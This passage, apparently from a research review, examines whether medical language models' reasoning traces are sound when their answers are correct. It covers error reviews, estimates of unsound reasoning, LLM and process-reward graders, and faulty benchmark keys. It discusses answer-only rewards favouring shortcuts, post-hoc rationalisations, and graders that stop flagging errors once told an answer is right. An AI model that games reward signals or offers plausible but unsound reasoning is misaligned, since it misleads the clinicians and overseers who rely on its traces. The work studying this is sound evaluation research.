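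Seventeen of the 32 models had full visible traces, and a language model scored 1,008 of these traces on an adapted R-IDEA scale. The mean score was 8.2 out of 10, and 91% of the traces reached the 6-point threshold for high quality. Yet mean accuracy across the 32 models was only 56%. Because a language model did the scoring, the result is not direct evidence of how physicians would grade these traces, but it does suggest that traces can easily take the form the scale rewards.

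Models with higher R-IDEA scores tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.56, or about 31% of the variation in accuracy between models. Accuracy was more closely related to how much of the available information a model had requested (a correlation of 0.69). The models obtained about 57% of this information in the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, often without the genetic results that determine the treatment.

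A physician who reads only the trace could miss that the model failed to order a test. The trace may explain every result the model has, weigh the diagnoses sensibly, and contain nothing that looks wrong, because the missing result is not there to contradict it. To catch the omission, a supervising doctor would have to know which tests were available and notice which ones the model did not order.

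### Where wrong answers went wrong

In an error review, the reviewer takes a response that the answer key marks as wrong and looks for the fault that caused the error. Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, did this for DeepSeek-R1 on 100 randomly chosen MedQA questions, of which it answered 93 correctly. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 outperforms Gemini 2.0 Pro, OpenAI o1, and o3-mini*, gave four models 130 ophthalmology exam questions in Chinese and English. Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, used 162 clinical scenarios, each with and without answer options. For the study that produced MentalSeek-Dx, psychiatrists reviewed errors by 18 other models on real patient records.

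| Study | Wrong responses reviewed | Reviewers | Text reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moëll and colleagues | 7 | One clinician, an author | Raw trace |
| Xu and colleagues | About 285, calculated from the accuracies | Two ophthalmologists, both authors | The models' responses |
| Sun and colleagues | 360, 20 from each model | 12 psychiatrists | The models' outputs, some without reasoning |
| Bajwa and colleagues | 86 | The author team, including three clinicians | Explanation written on request |

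In the ophthalmology study, the two main causes of wrong diagnoses were ignoring an important part of the patient's history and ignoring an important sign on examination. This held for all four models in both languages. On questions about management, the most common errors were misinterpreting medical data and choosing a test or treatment that is not the usual first choice.

In the psychiatric review, 25% of the errors were wrong inferences, where the model identified the symptoms but reasoned from them to the wrong disorder. In another 22%, the model listed possible diagnoses without identifying the correct one. Omitted symptoms accounted for 21%, but this figure is hard to interpret because the paper's list of error definitions does not include "symptom omission". Typing errors and refusals together made up only 11%. The paper also reports no measure of agreement between reviewers. Twelve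 psychiatrists reviewed 30 cases each, for a total of 360, so apparently only one person judged each error.

This study is the most relevant one here because its 18 models included ClinicalGPT-R1 and two sizes of HuatuoGPT-o1, whose developers trained them with rewards for correct answers. These three models made 60 of the 360 errors, but Sun and colleagues do not report their faults separately. They describe one case in which the larger HuatuoGPT-o1 chose the right category of illness but the wrong disorder within it. The model had assumed conditions that the patient's record did not mention. A psychiatrist with access to the record could catch that kind of factual error fairly easily.

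DeepSeek-R1's seven wrong answers on MedQA include errors that are harder to catch. In one case, a patient had a sudden loss of blood flow to a leg. The model recognised the emergency, identified an irregular heartbeat as the likely source of the clot and recommended surgery to remove it. But the question was about the next step, which was to start heparin, a drug that stops clots from growing. The omission is easy to miss because almost everything in the trace is right.

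Another wrong answer resulted from a single factual error. The question described an enzyme found in most tissues, and the model correctly identified it as hexokinase and noted its high affinity for glucose. It then said the enzyme has a high maximum reaction rate, when the rate is actually low, so it picked the wrong option. A clinician who has forgotten their biochemistry would probably miss this error.

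### How far to trust the error labels

The two ophthalmologists agreed very well on the causes of the errors, with a kappa of 0.885. This is much higher than physicians usually reach when they grade open-ended qualities such as completeness. But their task was easier, because they knew that each answer was wrong and chose its cause from five categories they had settled on after a trial with 60 questions. The kappa doesn't show whether they would have flagged the same traces without the answer key.

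A reviewer who knows that the answer is wrong will also keep looking until they find a fault, and sometimes that fault is debatable. One ophthalmology question was about how to distinguish an inflamed tear gland from a mass that resembles a tumour. The answer key and DeepSeek-R1 listed blood tests and ultrasound, while Gemini 2.0 Pro and o1 chose MRI. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that MRI can also distinguish the two conditions and that its cost rules it out as a first choice, so the reasoning of Gemini 2.0 Pro and o1 about the disease may have been good.

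One of DeepSeek-R1's errors on MedQA is similar. The patient had porphyria cutanea tarda, a disease that causes blistering in sunlight, and the model recommended hydroxychloroquine instead of regular blood removal. Both are recognised treatments. The reviewing clinician considered blood removal the first choice and said the model had given too much weight to a normal iron level. The criticism is fair, but this mistake is much smaller than missing the heparin, and counting each as one error hides that difference.

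### Longer reasoning and wrong answers

Moëll and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers tended to have much longer traces than its correct ones. They suggest that a long trace may reflect uncertainty or an attempt to rationalise a wrong conclusion, and propose that clinicians could have more confidence in responses of under 5,000 characters. Bajwa and colleagues also report longer traces for wrong answers. Difficult questions could explain the pattern just as well, since they take longer to reason through and are more often answered incorrectly. The 5,000-character cut-off is at best a rough guide, because the MedQA study had only seven wrong answers.

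Length seems to have the opposite effect when graders compare models. In the pancreatic cancer study, the surgeons rated DeepSeek-R1's answers (median 544 characters) as more comprehensive than o1's (median 248), although accuracy was about the same. On the 162 clinical scenarios, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 13.1 reasoning steps per case and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4.4, but Gemini was right more often (88.9% against 80.9% without answer options). More steps evidently do not mean better reasoning, although they may well look more thorough to a grader.

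A length limit would also not prevent shortcuts, since a model can take one and still reach the right answer in a very short trace. The Med-RLVR model's reasoning became shorter when it began to state the answer first. If clinicians treated brevity as a sign of reliability, they would accept the correct answers whose reasoning most needs checking.

### The correct answers that nobody reviewed

A peer reviewer of the study by Bajwa and colleagues asked whether DeepSeek-R1 might have reached correct diagnoses through incorrect reasoning. In *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews*, Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026) called this an excellent point but said that, within the scope of the study, they had been unable to assess reasoning steps beyond determining accuracy.

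Two models answered 162 scenarios in two formats, producing 648 responses. The error review covered only the 86 incorrect ones. The paper still concludes that DeepSeek-R1 showed "moderate-to-excellent accuracy and reasoning". There is plenty of evidence for the accuracy claim, but nobody had checked the reasoning steps in the 562 correct responses, which were 87% of the total.

The models had to cite literature, and the authors judged whether the references were related to the case, which provides a partial check. In the open-ended responses they reviewed, DeepSeek-R1 gave an average of 18.7 references per case, of which 5.2 (about 28%) were unrelated. Gemini 3 Pro gave an average of 22.5, of which 1.9 (about 8%) were unrelated. An unrelated reference cannot support a diagnosis, even a correct one. Both models ran on Perplexity, an AI search platform, which may account for some of the unrelated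 references.

Moëll and colleagues make a similar unsupported inference. They write that DeepSeek-R1 "demonstrated sound clinical judgment" apart from the errors, but under their protocol the clinician reviewed only the errors. Suppose two models miss the same seven questions out of 100 for the same reasons. One has sound reasoning behind all 93 of its correct answers, and the other behind only 50. The share of correct answers with unsound reasoning, U, is zero for the first model and 46% for the second, but a review of the seven misses would produce the same report for both.

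Wrong answers are also a poor guide to the kinds of error behind correct ones. Reviewers of wrong answers look for faults that changed the answer, such as the missed heparin. Any faults behind a correct answer did not prevent the model from reaching it, as with the false claim that nitrofurantoin reaches high levels in kidney tissue. A clinician who learned from these reviews to watch for ignored history and signs would be well prepared for wrong answers, but might miss a false reason given for the right drug.

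Xu and colleagues compared the models' reasoning on the 63 questions that all four answered correctly in both languages. The models followed a similar pattern, starting with the history, moving on to the signs and then ruling out the alternatives. The researchers say that this resembles how doctors work. They describe the order of the reasoning but don't report how many false statements or missing steps it contained.

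### Reviews of right and wrong answers together

Reviewers can mark errors wherever they occur instead of starting from the answer key. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) had physicians review model responses this way, using published case records from the New England Journal of Medicine. The models had to put the events of a case in order, interpret laboratory results or predict the diagnosis. The physicians highlighted false or unsupported passages, chose a type of error from a menu and assigned a level of risk. In one example, a response misreported the emergency department findings by giving the patient an irregular pulse, an error a physician can mark whether or not the final diagnosis is right. However, the physicians graded responses to set tasks rather than raw traces.

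Braitsch and colleagues also searched for errors in traces regardless of the outcome. They report errors in 89 of the 1,008 traces (8.8%), mostly because the model stopped looking after one plausible explanation, settled on a diagnosis too early or stuck to its first impression. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, annotated the errors rather than a panel of haematologists, and did so while assigning the R-IDEA scores.

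One author checked the model's scoring on a random sample of 50 entries. At a rate of 8.8%, such a sample would contain only four or five traces with a marked error, too few to show how reliable the annotations are. The paper gives no agreement figure for this check. It reports a kappa of 0.80 between an automated grader and a haematologist, but that grader was a different model, GPT-5 Mini, and it graded diagnoses and treatment plans.

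Claude models also did well under Claude's grading. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest R-IDEA score, and two of the three models with the lowest error rate, 1.7%, were Claude models. These results may reflect the models' quality, because Claude Opus 4.6 was also the most accurate of the 32 models when graded by GPT-5 Mini. Without physicians' labels for the same traces, there is no way to tell how much of the result is favouritism.

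The 8.8% probably underestimates unsound reasoning. The annotation scheme excluded missed findings and incomplete work-ups because other parts of the study measured them, so it left out much of what counts as an omitted step. Across all 32 models, 17.0% of diagnoses in the first round and 11.6% in the last were completely wrong, both higher than the share of traces with a marked error. Some of those diagnoses presumably came from traces in which the annotating model found nothing wrong, given the information the diagnosing model had requested. The 8.8% also combines traces that led to correct and incorrect diagnoses, so it gives no value for U.

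## Unsound reasoning behind correct answers

Estimates of U, the share of correct answers with unsound reasoning, range from 13% to 60% in the medical studies that allow one. The range is wide partly because the researchers counted different things as flaws, and partly because some of them graded very few answers. None of the researchers graded HuatuoGPT-o1, AlphaMed or the other medical models described earlier.

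### Reasons written before the answer

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could read images. The researchers gave the model 207 multiple-choice questions from a picture quiz in the New England Journal of Medicine and prompted it to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer. For each question, one physician from the matching specialty graded the three parts as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and could consult the official answer and explanation.

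GPT-4V chose the right option on 169 questions (81.6%), compared with 77.8% for physicians working without reference material. But 60 of its correct answers (35.5%) had a flaw in at least one part of the reasoning. The 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts is about 29% to 43%.

The image description was flawed in 27.2% of the correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. Some answers had more than one of these flaws, so the percentages add up to more than the 35.5% of correct answers that had any flaw. Between 12% and 21% of the correct answers had a flaw in knowledge or reasoning, depending on how often the two occurred together. That range is the fairer comparison for a text-only model. The figures are also old, and they come from GPT-4V, which was not a reasoning model and was told to be concise.

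The physicians could give "partially correct" for a missed minor detail or a skipped step, so the 35.5% probably includes some small faults. They may also have missed some flaws. When a second physician graded 34 of the cases, agreement (kappa) was 0.47 for the image descriptions, 0.56 for knowledge and 0.70 for reasoning. Across the nine specialties, physicians who answered more questions correctly themselves tended to find more flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Jin and colleagues suggest that skill at answering questions and skill at finding flaws may go together. If so, the weaker graders missed flaws and 35.5% is too low, although nine physicians is a small sample.

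A newer study, *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026), used 108 text-only questions from the Spanish residency exam, which medical graduates sit to compete for specialist training posts. The questions were chosen from those with published physician comments on at least two options. For each option, four open models had to indicate whether it was the one to mark and give a one-sentence reason, before stating a final answer. Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta, compared each reason with the physician's comment and labelled it as the same, different but valid, or wrong. The "wrong" label included reasons that were unsupported, irrelevant or too vague.

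A correct answer counted as flawed if the model rejected at least one of the other options for a wrong reason. This happened in 13% (95% interval 7% to 24%) of the 67 correct answers from Gemma-3-27B and 38% (27% to 51%) of the 60 from Qwen3-8B, the smallest model. The judge labelled 11% to 21% of all the reasons for rejecting an option as wrong, depending on the model.

MedGemma-27B is a version of Gemma-3-27B that Google tuned for medicine. Its reasoning was unsound in 15% of its correct answers, which is not detectably different from the 13% for the original. But with only about 70 correct answers from each model, the study could have missed a change of 10 percentage points in either direction from medical tuning.

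These rates depend on a language model's judgement, and no physician checked its labels. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues published one of its mistakes. In a question about a patient with advanced diabetic kidney disease, one answer option was that heavy protein loss in the urine was unlikely. The models rejected this option because heavy protein loss is likely. The physician gave the same reason, but the judging model labelled it as wrong for three of the four models. One of the three was Gemma-3-27B, which had only nine flagged answers, and this mistake may account for one of them.

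The format also limits what the study can show about reasoning traces. A single sentence leaves little room for a proper argument, and the researchers had turned off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which it writes a long trace before answering. Asking for reasons also changed the answers. On the same 108 questions, Gemma-3-27B got 77% right when it gave only an option number and 62% when it had to explain its answer.

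The models' confidence in correct answers differed by no more than about 2 percentage points between those with a wrong reason and those with sound reasons. A supervising clinician therefore could not have used confidence to decide which correct-looking answers to check.

### Reasons written after the diagnosis

The most alarming figures come from *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning* by Maharana, Verma and colleagues (2025). They tested six general chat models on patients with joint pain at a hospital in Bhubaneswar, India: Qwen2, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They report that the best model recognised rheumatoid arthritis with about 95% accuracy, but that nearly 68% of the reasoning was incorrect. *Reasoning4Sciences*, a survey of language models in research by Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues (2026), repeats both figures but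 wrongly attributes them to a reasoning model.

The 95% is less impressive than it looks. It is the best result from 24 combinations of model and set-up, many of which scored between 70% and 85% on the same 60 patients. About 85% of the patients in the dataset had the disease, so always answering "rheumatoid arthritis" would score about 85% if the test group had the same mix.

The experts graded the reasoning for only ten patients, five with the disease and five without. They labelled each explanation as correct or as having a minor or major flaw. Maharana and colleagues describe the 68% in one place as a share of "reasoning tokens" and in another as a share of explanations. In their results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each in four set-ups, a similar share of the explanations had flaws, 70% on average. That average includes patients whom the models misdiagnosed, so the 68% is probably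 not a value for U.

U can be calculated for one of the set-ups, in which the models could look up similar patients in the hospital's records. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both diagnosed all ten patients correctly, but the experts accepted only four of the ten explanations from each model, so U was 60% for both. With ten patients, the 95% interval is 31% to 83%.

The explanations that the experts graded were post-hoc rationalizations rather than the reasoning behind the diagnoses. The first prompt told the model to output only a diagnosis. A separate prompt then gave it the patient's details and a diagnosis, and asked for reasons for and against that diagnosis.

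In one of the published explanations, Gemini 2.0 Flash cites "a prior diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis" as evidence for rheumatoid arthritis. The only such diagnosis in the patient's record is the doctor's final one, so the model seems to have used the answer as evidence for the answer. It also counts pain that worsens with activity and improves with rest as evidence for the disease. The usual pattern in this disease is the opposite, as the researchers had written in the prompt.

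The same group later tested newer models, including several reasoning models. For *Right Diagnoses For the Wrong Reasons*, a conference abstract by Verma, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), three rheumatology clinicians rated explanations for 50 new cases. They judged 36 of the 50 explanations from Gemini 2.0 Flash to be correct, 28 from DeepSeek R1 70B, 10 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6 from Alibaba's QwQ. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did best, is the only one of these four that is not a reasoning model.

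These counts include both right and wrong diagnoses, but they still set limits on U. In its best set-up, DeepSeek R1 70B diagnosed 41 of 50 cases correctly (82%). If its 28 correct explanations come from the same set-up, then between 13 and 22 of the 41 correct diagnoses had a flawed explanation, and U lies between 32% and 54%. This range is rough because Verma and colleagues do not say which set-up the explanations came from or how well the three clinicians agreed. The model is probably a smaller one that DeepSeek trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces, rather than DeepSeek-R1 itself.

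The table lists the results for correct answers only. The intervals for the first two studies are calculated from their counts.

| Study | Model | Correct answers | Graded by | U | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4V | 169 | One physician per question | 36% | 29–43% |
| Maharana and colleagues | GPT-4o, with records | 10 | Arthritis experts | 60% | 31–83% |
| Maharana and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash, with records | 10 | Arthritis experts | 60% | 31–83% |
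| Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 60 | Language model | 38% | 27–51% |
| Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 79 | Language model | 19% | 12–29% |
| Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues | MedGemma-27B | 72 | Language model | 15% | 9–25% |
| Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B | 67 | Language model | 13% | 7–24% |

### What this implies for answer-only training

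These studies do not establish U for a medical model trained with answer-only rewards. The psychiatrists who reviewed HuatuoGPT-o1 and ClinicalGPT-R1 looked only at wrong diagnoses. The accuracy gain from answer-only rewards is not enough to determine U either, because the gain could come from better reasoning or from shortcuts.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly before training, and 12 of those answers have unsound reasoning, so U is 20%. Training then raises its score by 15 points to 75, a gain about as large as the largest in AlphaMed's pilot. If the model reached all 15 new correct answers through sound reasoning, U falls to 12/75, or 16%. If it reached them through shortcuts, U rises to 27/75, or 36%. The exam score and the total reward are both 75 in either case.

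*Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering* (Liu, Liu and Wright, 2026) provides some evidence about the raw traces of a related model, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reward-trained DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI's language model GPT-5-mini searched the traces for claims that contradicted medical facts or the question. On MedQA, the DeepSeek model was right 57% of the time and made an average of 2.6 such claims per trace. A physician-led manual check of 100 claims across three sets of questions confirmed 96% of the labels.

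The study does not report false claims separately for correct and incorrect answers. If the traces for correct answers contained no false claims, the traces for incorrect answers would need about six each to produce the overall average. This is possible but unlikely, so a good number of the correct answers probably had at least one false claim in their traces.

### How much a flaw matters

A model may make a false claim in its trace and withdraw it before reaching the conclusion. If the claim stands, it may be incidental, meaning that the argument for the answer works without it. But if the conclusion depends on the claim, the trace gives no sound argument for the answer, even though the answer is right.

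In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) sorted errors in physics in roughly this way. They had three recent, powerful models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each solve 79 very hard problems in numbered steps. Two language models looked for the earliest false step in all 237 solutions, physicists separately did the same for 174 of them, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained an error.

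In 8 of the 24 solutions, the model either corrected the error or made it while exploring an approach. In 7, the error was in a side remark the question did not require, and in another 7, a mistake in the calculation happened not to change the result. Only 2 solutions, about 1% of the correct ones, lacked a valid argument for the answer.

One of those two problems was whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model answered "down" and gave a decrease in amplitude as the reason. The answer is correct, but the frequency goes down because the mute adds mass, and the model's explanation was about amplitude instead of frequency.

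A 1% rate would be reassuring in medicine, but there are good reasons to expect a higher one. The physics problems had no answer options to guess from, and the researchers left out problems that required only factual recall. The physics graders also did not count a missing justification as an error, whereas omitted steps are one of the main things physicians look for.

None of the medical studies sorted flaws by their role, but some published examples are detailed enough to sort that way. The grades "minor" and "major" measure severity, which is not quite the same as role.

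GPT-4V correctly diagnosed a severe form of syphilis from several pieces of evidence but failed to link two skin lesions, seen from different angles, to the same cause. This error was incidental because the other evidence still supported the diagnosis. In another case, the model chose the right explanation for a patient's abnormal pupils without giving a sound reason to exclude the Argyll Robertson pupil, a sign of late syphilis that can look similar. This flaw weakened the support for its answer because a serious alternative had not been ruled out.

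The Spanish exam provides another example of a conclusion that depends on a flaw in the reasoning. A former smoker with chronic lung disease had developed clubbing, a swelling of the fingertips, and the correct answer was lung cancer. MedGemma-27B rejected pulmonary fibrosis, claiming that it does not usually cause clubbing, but fibrosis is a classic cause. In the exam commentary, the physician rejected fibrosis because clubbing from the other conditions does not come on so suddenly. Without the false claim, the model's one-sentence reason gives no grounds for preferring cancer to fibrosis.

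Other flaws are harder to classify. One patient had a week of worsening back pain, a slight fever and a normal X-ray, and the correct answer was an infection of the spine. Qwen3-8B rejected ankylosing hyperostosis, a condition in which extra bone grows along the spine, by claiming that it takes more than an X-ray to diagnose. Doctors do diagnose it by X-ray, so the normal image was a good reason to reject it. The model's false claim obscures that reason, and physicians could reasonably disagree about whether the final answer depended on the claim.

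Withdrawn errors are probably rare in these studies, because the models wrote short explanations and had little room to backtrack.

The incidental errors matter more or less depending on what the trace is for. In physics, they do little harm once someone has the right answer. But a clinician may remember a false explanation, such as the claim about nitrofurantoin and kidney tissue, and apply it to another patient.

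### Graders who know the answer

Most of the physicians and experts in this literature know the right answer when they grade. Yeadon and colleagues tested how knowing the answer affects grading by having eight language models look for errors in the physics solutions, first without the correct answer and then with it. The prompt that included the answer also warned that a correct result does not imply sound reasoning.

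Knowing the answer helped the graders catch errors in solutions with a wrong result, raising the share they flagged by 30 percentage points. It did not help with the 24 solutions that had a correct result but contained an error, where the share flagged fell by 8 points (95% interval −20 to +3).

The researchers then took solutions with a wrong result and told seven of the graders that this result was correct. The share of these solutions that the graders flagged was 39 percentage points lower than when they were given no answer. In 177 cases, a grader given no answer had found the step where the solution first went wrong. When told that the result was correct, the same grader accepted the solution in 98 of those cases (55%).

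This experiment did not include physicians, who may be less suggestible than language models. But the physicians who graded GPT-4V could see the official answer throughout. If they were even slightly more lenient when GPT-4V's answer matched it, they will have missed flaws in the responses that determine U.

### Correct answers and faulty keys

In all of these figures, an answer counts as correct if it matches the key, and keys contain mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues found that 16 of the 99 physics problems they examined closely had a wrong or physically meaningless reference answer. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found that two published sources of answers to the Spanish exam disagreed on 43 of 773 questions. For the analysis of reasons, they dropped 15 questions on which the commenting physician disagreed with the key.

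MedQA has similar faults. OpenAI's o1 answered 63 of 1,273 questions incorrectly, and Liu and colleagues traced those 63 back to their original question banks. Fourteen depended on a figure that was in the original question but is missing from MedQA. Another 12 were ambiguous, and the question banks had since corrected them. This left 37 clear errors by the model, so 41% of its apparent mistakes were on faulty questions.

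A faulty question can cause a soundly reasoned answer to be scored as wrong. One of the ambiguous questions describes a 78-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease who keeps losing things and has bacteria in her urine. A doctor could read her forgetfulness as confusion caused by an infection and prescribe an antibiotic. The corrected version makes clear that the forgetfulness is part of her known dementia, which supports giving no treatment. A trace that argued carefully for the antibiotic would count as a wrong answer and would not be included in U.

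The opposite can also happen, and this matters more for U. Another question describes a baby with a heart murmur, and the intended answer is a missing piece of chromosome 22. The corrected version adds that the baby's muscles go into spasm when a nurse takes her blood pressure, which points to this condition rather than to the effects of alcohol in pregnancy. A model that chose the chromosome answer from the original wording would get credit for it, even though the question left out the finding needed to distinguish the two conditions.

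The audit did not cover the 1,210 questions that o1 answered correctly, so nobody knows how many of them are faulty. If o1 answered half of the questions with missing figures correctly, its correct answers would include another 14 such questions, or about 1%. Even several times that number would not explain the values of U in the table, so most of the flaws counted there were probably not caused by the answer key.

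A sound trace for one of these questions would state that the figure is missing. Neither o1 nor o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, identified any of the 14 missing figures or any of the ambiguities. GPT-5.2 Pro, a later OpenAI model, identified five missing figures and one ambiguity.

Med-RLVR and AlphaMed were trained on questions from MedQA. The audit covered only the test questions, but the training questions come from the same kinds of sources and may well have the same faults. One test question, about why a woman is short of breath, relies on a missing graph of the pressure and volume in her heart. If a training question is missing a similar graph, an answer-only reward gives full marks to a trace with the right option and made-up graph findings, and nothing to a trace that notes the missing graph and gives no answer.

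## Automated graders checked against physicians

Physician grading is slow. In *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) had ten medical experts grade explanations for 500 questions. The experts took an average of about 62 hours, or roughly seven minutes per question, while a language model took about five hours in total. Most large studies therefore use a model to grade, so it matters how closely these models agree with physicians, and on which kinds of error.

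### Three kinds of automated grader

An LLM judge is a language model that researchers prompt to grade another model's output. The simplest kind receives only the question and the explanation. Zhou and colleagues prompted theirs to estimate how many reasoning steps the question requires, then count how many of those steps the explanation contains. The score is the second number divided by the first.

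Researchers can also give the judge an expert rationale, a list of steps that medical experts wrote beforehand. The judge checks whether the explanation supports each step, and the score is the share of steps it supports.

Suppose the experts' list for the pregnant woman with burning on urination has four steps: her symptoms suggest a bladder infection, the lack of fever and kidney tenderness argues against a kidney infection, nitrofurantoin is suitable in the second trimester, and ciprofloxacin and doxycycline are not. A trace that omits only the step about kidney infection scores 3/4. A judge without the list might decide that only three steps are needed, find all three in the trace and give it full marks. Both scores could stay the same even if the trace also falsely claimed that nitrofurantoin reaches high levels in kidney tissue.

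A process reward model labels every step of a reasoning trace as correct or wrong. Developers usually make one by training a language model on traces with a label for each step. After each step of a new trace, the model gives a probability that the step is correct, and a probability below 0.5 flags the step as wrong.

The quality of a process reward model depends on where its training labels come from. Physicians or a language model can write the labels. Some developers instead have a model write many continuations from each step and label the step by how often they reach the correct answer. This method has the same weakness as answer-only rewards, since a false step that tends to lead to the right answer gets a good label. Zheng and colleagues point out that it also undervalues sound early steps whose continuations happen to fail.

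### Judges with and without an expert rationale

MedThink-Bench consists of 500 questions with expert rationales. Two physicians independently annotated each question, and a third settled disagreements. Zhou and colleagues compared automated scores with expert scores for explanations from twelve models. When the automated judge was given the expert rationale, its scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the model. Without the rationale, the correlation fell to between 0.01 and 0.27, so the judge's scores were a poor guide to which explanations the experts preferred.

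Without a rationale, the judge also scored explanations far too high. The experts found 45% of the required steps in explanations from Med42-70B, a medical model, while the judge found 48% with the rationale and 82% without it. Across all twelve models, the judge's averages without the rationale ranged from 82% to 91%, while the experts' ranged from 45% to 76%.

Part of the difference in correlation may come from the design. The paper describes the expert grading in two ways: the experts either decided for themselves how many steps a question needed or checked whether each step on the prepared list appeared. If they used the list, only the judge with the rationale was doing the same task as the experts. The high correlations would then show that a model can check for listed steps much as an expert does, which is useful but doesn't show that it can judge whether an argument is sound.

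One of the twelve models was the 70-billion-parameter version of HuatuoGPT-o1, which Chen and colleagues trained with rewards for correct answers. The judge found 74% of the experts' steps in its explanations, the second-highest score, although the model answered only 49% of the questions correctly. MedGemma-27B had the highest score (77%) and answered 38% correctly. OpenAI's o3 had a lower reasoning score than both but answered 69% correctly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that wrong answers can come with partly correct reasoning and right answers with flawed reasoning. Explanations can also score higher on a checklist by including a lot of relevant material, whether or not it helps reach an answer. Because the scores combine right and wrong answers, they can't be used to calculate U, the share of correct answers with unsound reasoning.

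Scores also depend on which model does the grading. Seven larger models gave the same set of explanations average scores between 52% and 55%, but three small ones (1 to 8 billion parameters) gave it averages between 70% and 89%.

The rationale can also be wrong. Zhou and colleagues criticise test sets, such as MedR-Bench, whose reference reasoning came from a language model.

### Grading each step: MedPRMBench

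MedPRMBench tests whether graders can find the wrong steps in a trace. Zheng and colleagues took correct reasoning traces for 6,500 test questions and had language models insert errors into a copy of each, using 14 error types. These include replacing a medical fact, inventing a finding, changing a number, removing a safety check and deleting a step that later ones depend on. A program compared the two versions to identify the changed steps. A physician then reviewed each pair, and in nearly all cases a second physician checked the review. In all, 86 physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals took part. The test set has 113,910 labelled steps.

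In one example, the correct diagnosis is immature teratoma, a type of tumour. Step 5 of the altered trace contains an invented result for alpha-fetoprotein (AFP), a blood marker for some tumours. Steps 8 and 9 use that result, and the trace still ends with the correct diagnosis. An answer-only reward would therefore give it full marks. A clinician who trusted the trace would believe that the patient had a blood test result that does not appear in the case. A grader has to compare step 5 with the case to catch the error.

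The main measure is the PRMScore, which averages two F1 scores, one for wrong steps and one for correct steps:

F1 (wrong) = 2 × wrong steps flagged / (all steps flagged + all wrong steps)

F1 (correct) = 2 × correct steps accepted / (all steps accepted + all correct steps)

The published rates imply that about 38 of every 100 steps in the altered traces are wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the best of the 20 models that Zheng and colleagues tested by prompting, flags about 30 of those 38 and 16 of the 62 correct steps. Its F1 is 2 × 30 / (46 + 38), or 0.71, for wrong steps and 2 × 46 / (54 + 62), or 0.79, for correct steps. The average is 0.75, close to the published 75.4%.

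The table gives the published rates for several graders as steps per hundred. Med-PRM is a medical process reward model that Yun, Sohn and colleagues released in 2025. The last row is an 8-billion-parameter model that Zheng and colleagues trained on 6,870 other questions from the same project.

| Grader | Wrong steps flagged (of 38) | Correct steps flagged (of 62) | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 16 | 75.4% |
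| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31 | 19 | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 17 | 67.8% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 15 | 15 | 57.9% |
| Med-PRM | 32 | 37 | 56.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 33 | 52 | 39.0% |
| Trained on MedPRMBench | 29 | 3 | 86.6% |

A PRMScore below about 40% means little, because a grader that accepts every step scores 38.5%, and QwQ-32B, which flags most steps, scores nearly the same. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B missed about 60% of the wrong steps, so learning to answer exam questions did not make it a good critic of medical reasoning.

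The trained model caught slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.4 but wrongly flagged far fewer correct steps, and it raised a false alarm in only 2.0% of the unaltered traces. The comparison favours it, however, because it was trained on errors from the same process that produced the test errors.

When a physician corrected a trace or its error labels, three language models voted on the correction, and Zheng and colleagues dropped the question if fewer than two supported it. This removed 1,600 of 14,981 questions (11%). GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all voted on error labels and were later among the graders tested. Dropping cases where models disagreed with physicians probably overstates how closely models agree with physicians. The effect may be small, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 63.6%.

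### Why omissions are harder to detect

The overall score conceals large differences between types of error. These are the shares of wrong steps that the trained model caught:

| Error inserted | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Altered number | 97.5% |
| Reasonable alternatives dismissed | 96.8% |
| Invented information | 86.4% |
| Narrowed list of diagnoses | 84.9% |
| Missing safety check | 68.8% |
| Replaced medical fact | 67.2% |
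| Missing prerequisite | 53.4% |

The model failed to flag nearly half of the missing prerequisites and about a third of the missing safety checks. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a trace that recommends a CT scan with contrast dye without first considering the patient's kidney function. The recommendation may be reasonable for most patients. To find the fault, a grader has to know that the dye can harm weak kidneys, decide that this patient needs the check, and confirm that no other step covers it. Because an omission leaves no sentence to label, the grader has to flag one of the remaining steps, which may itself be true.

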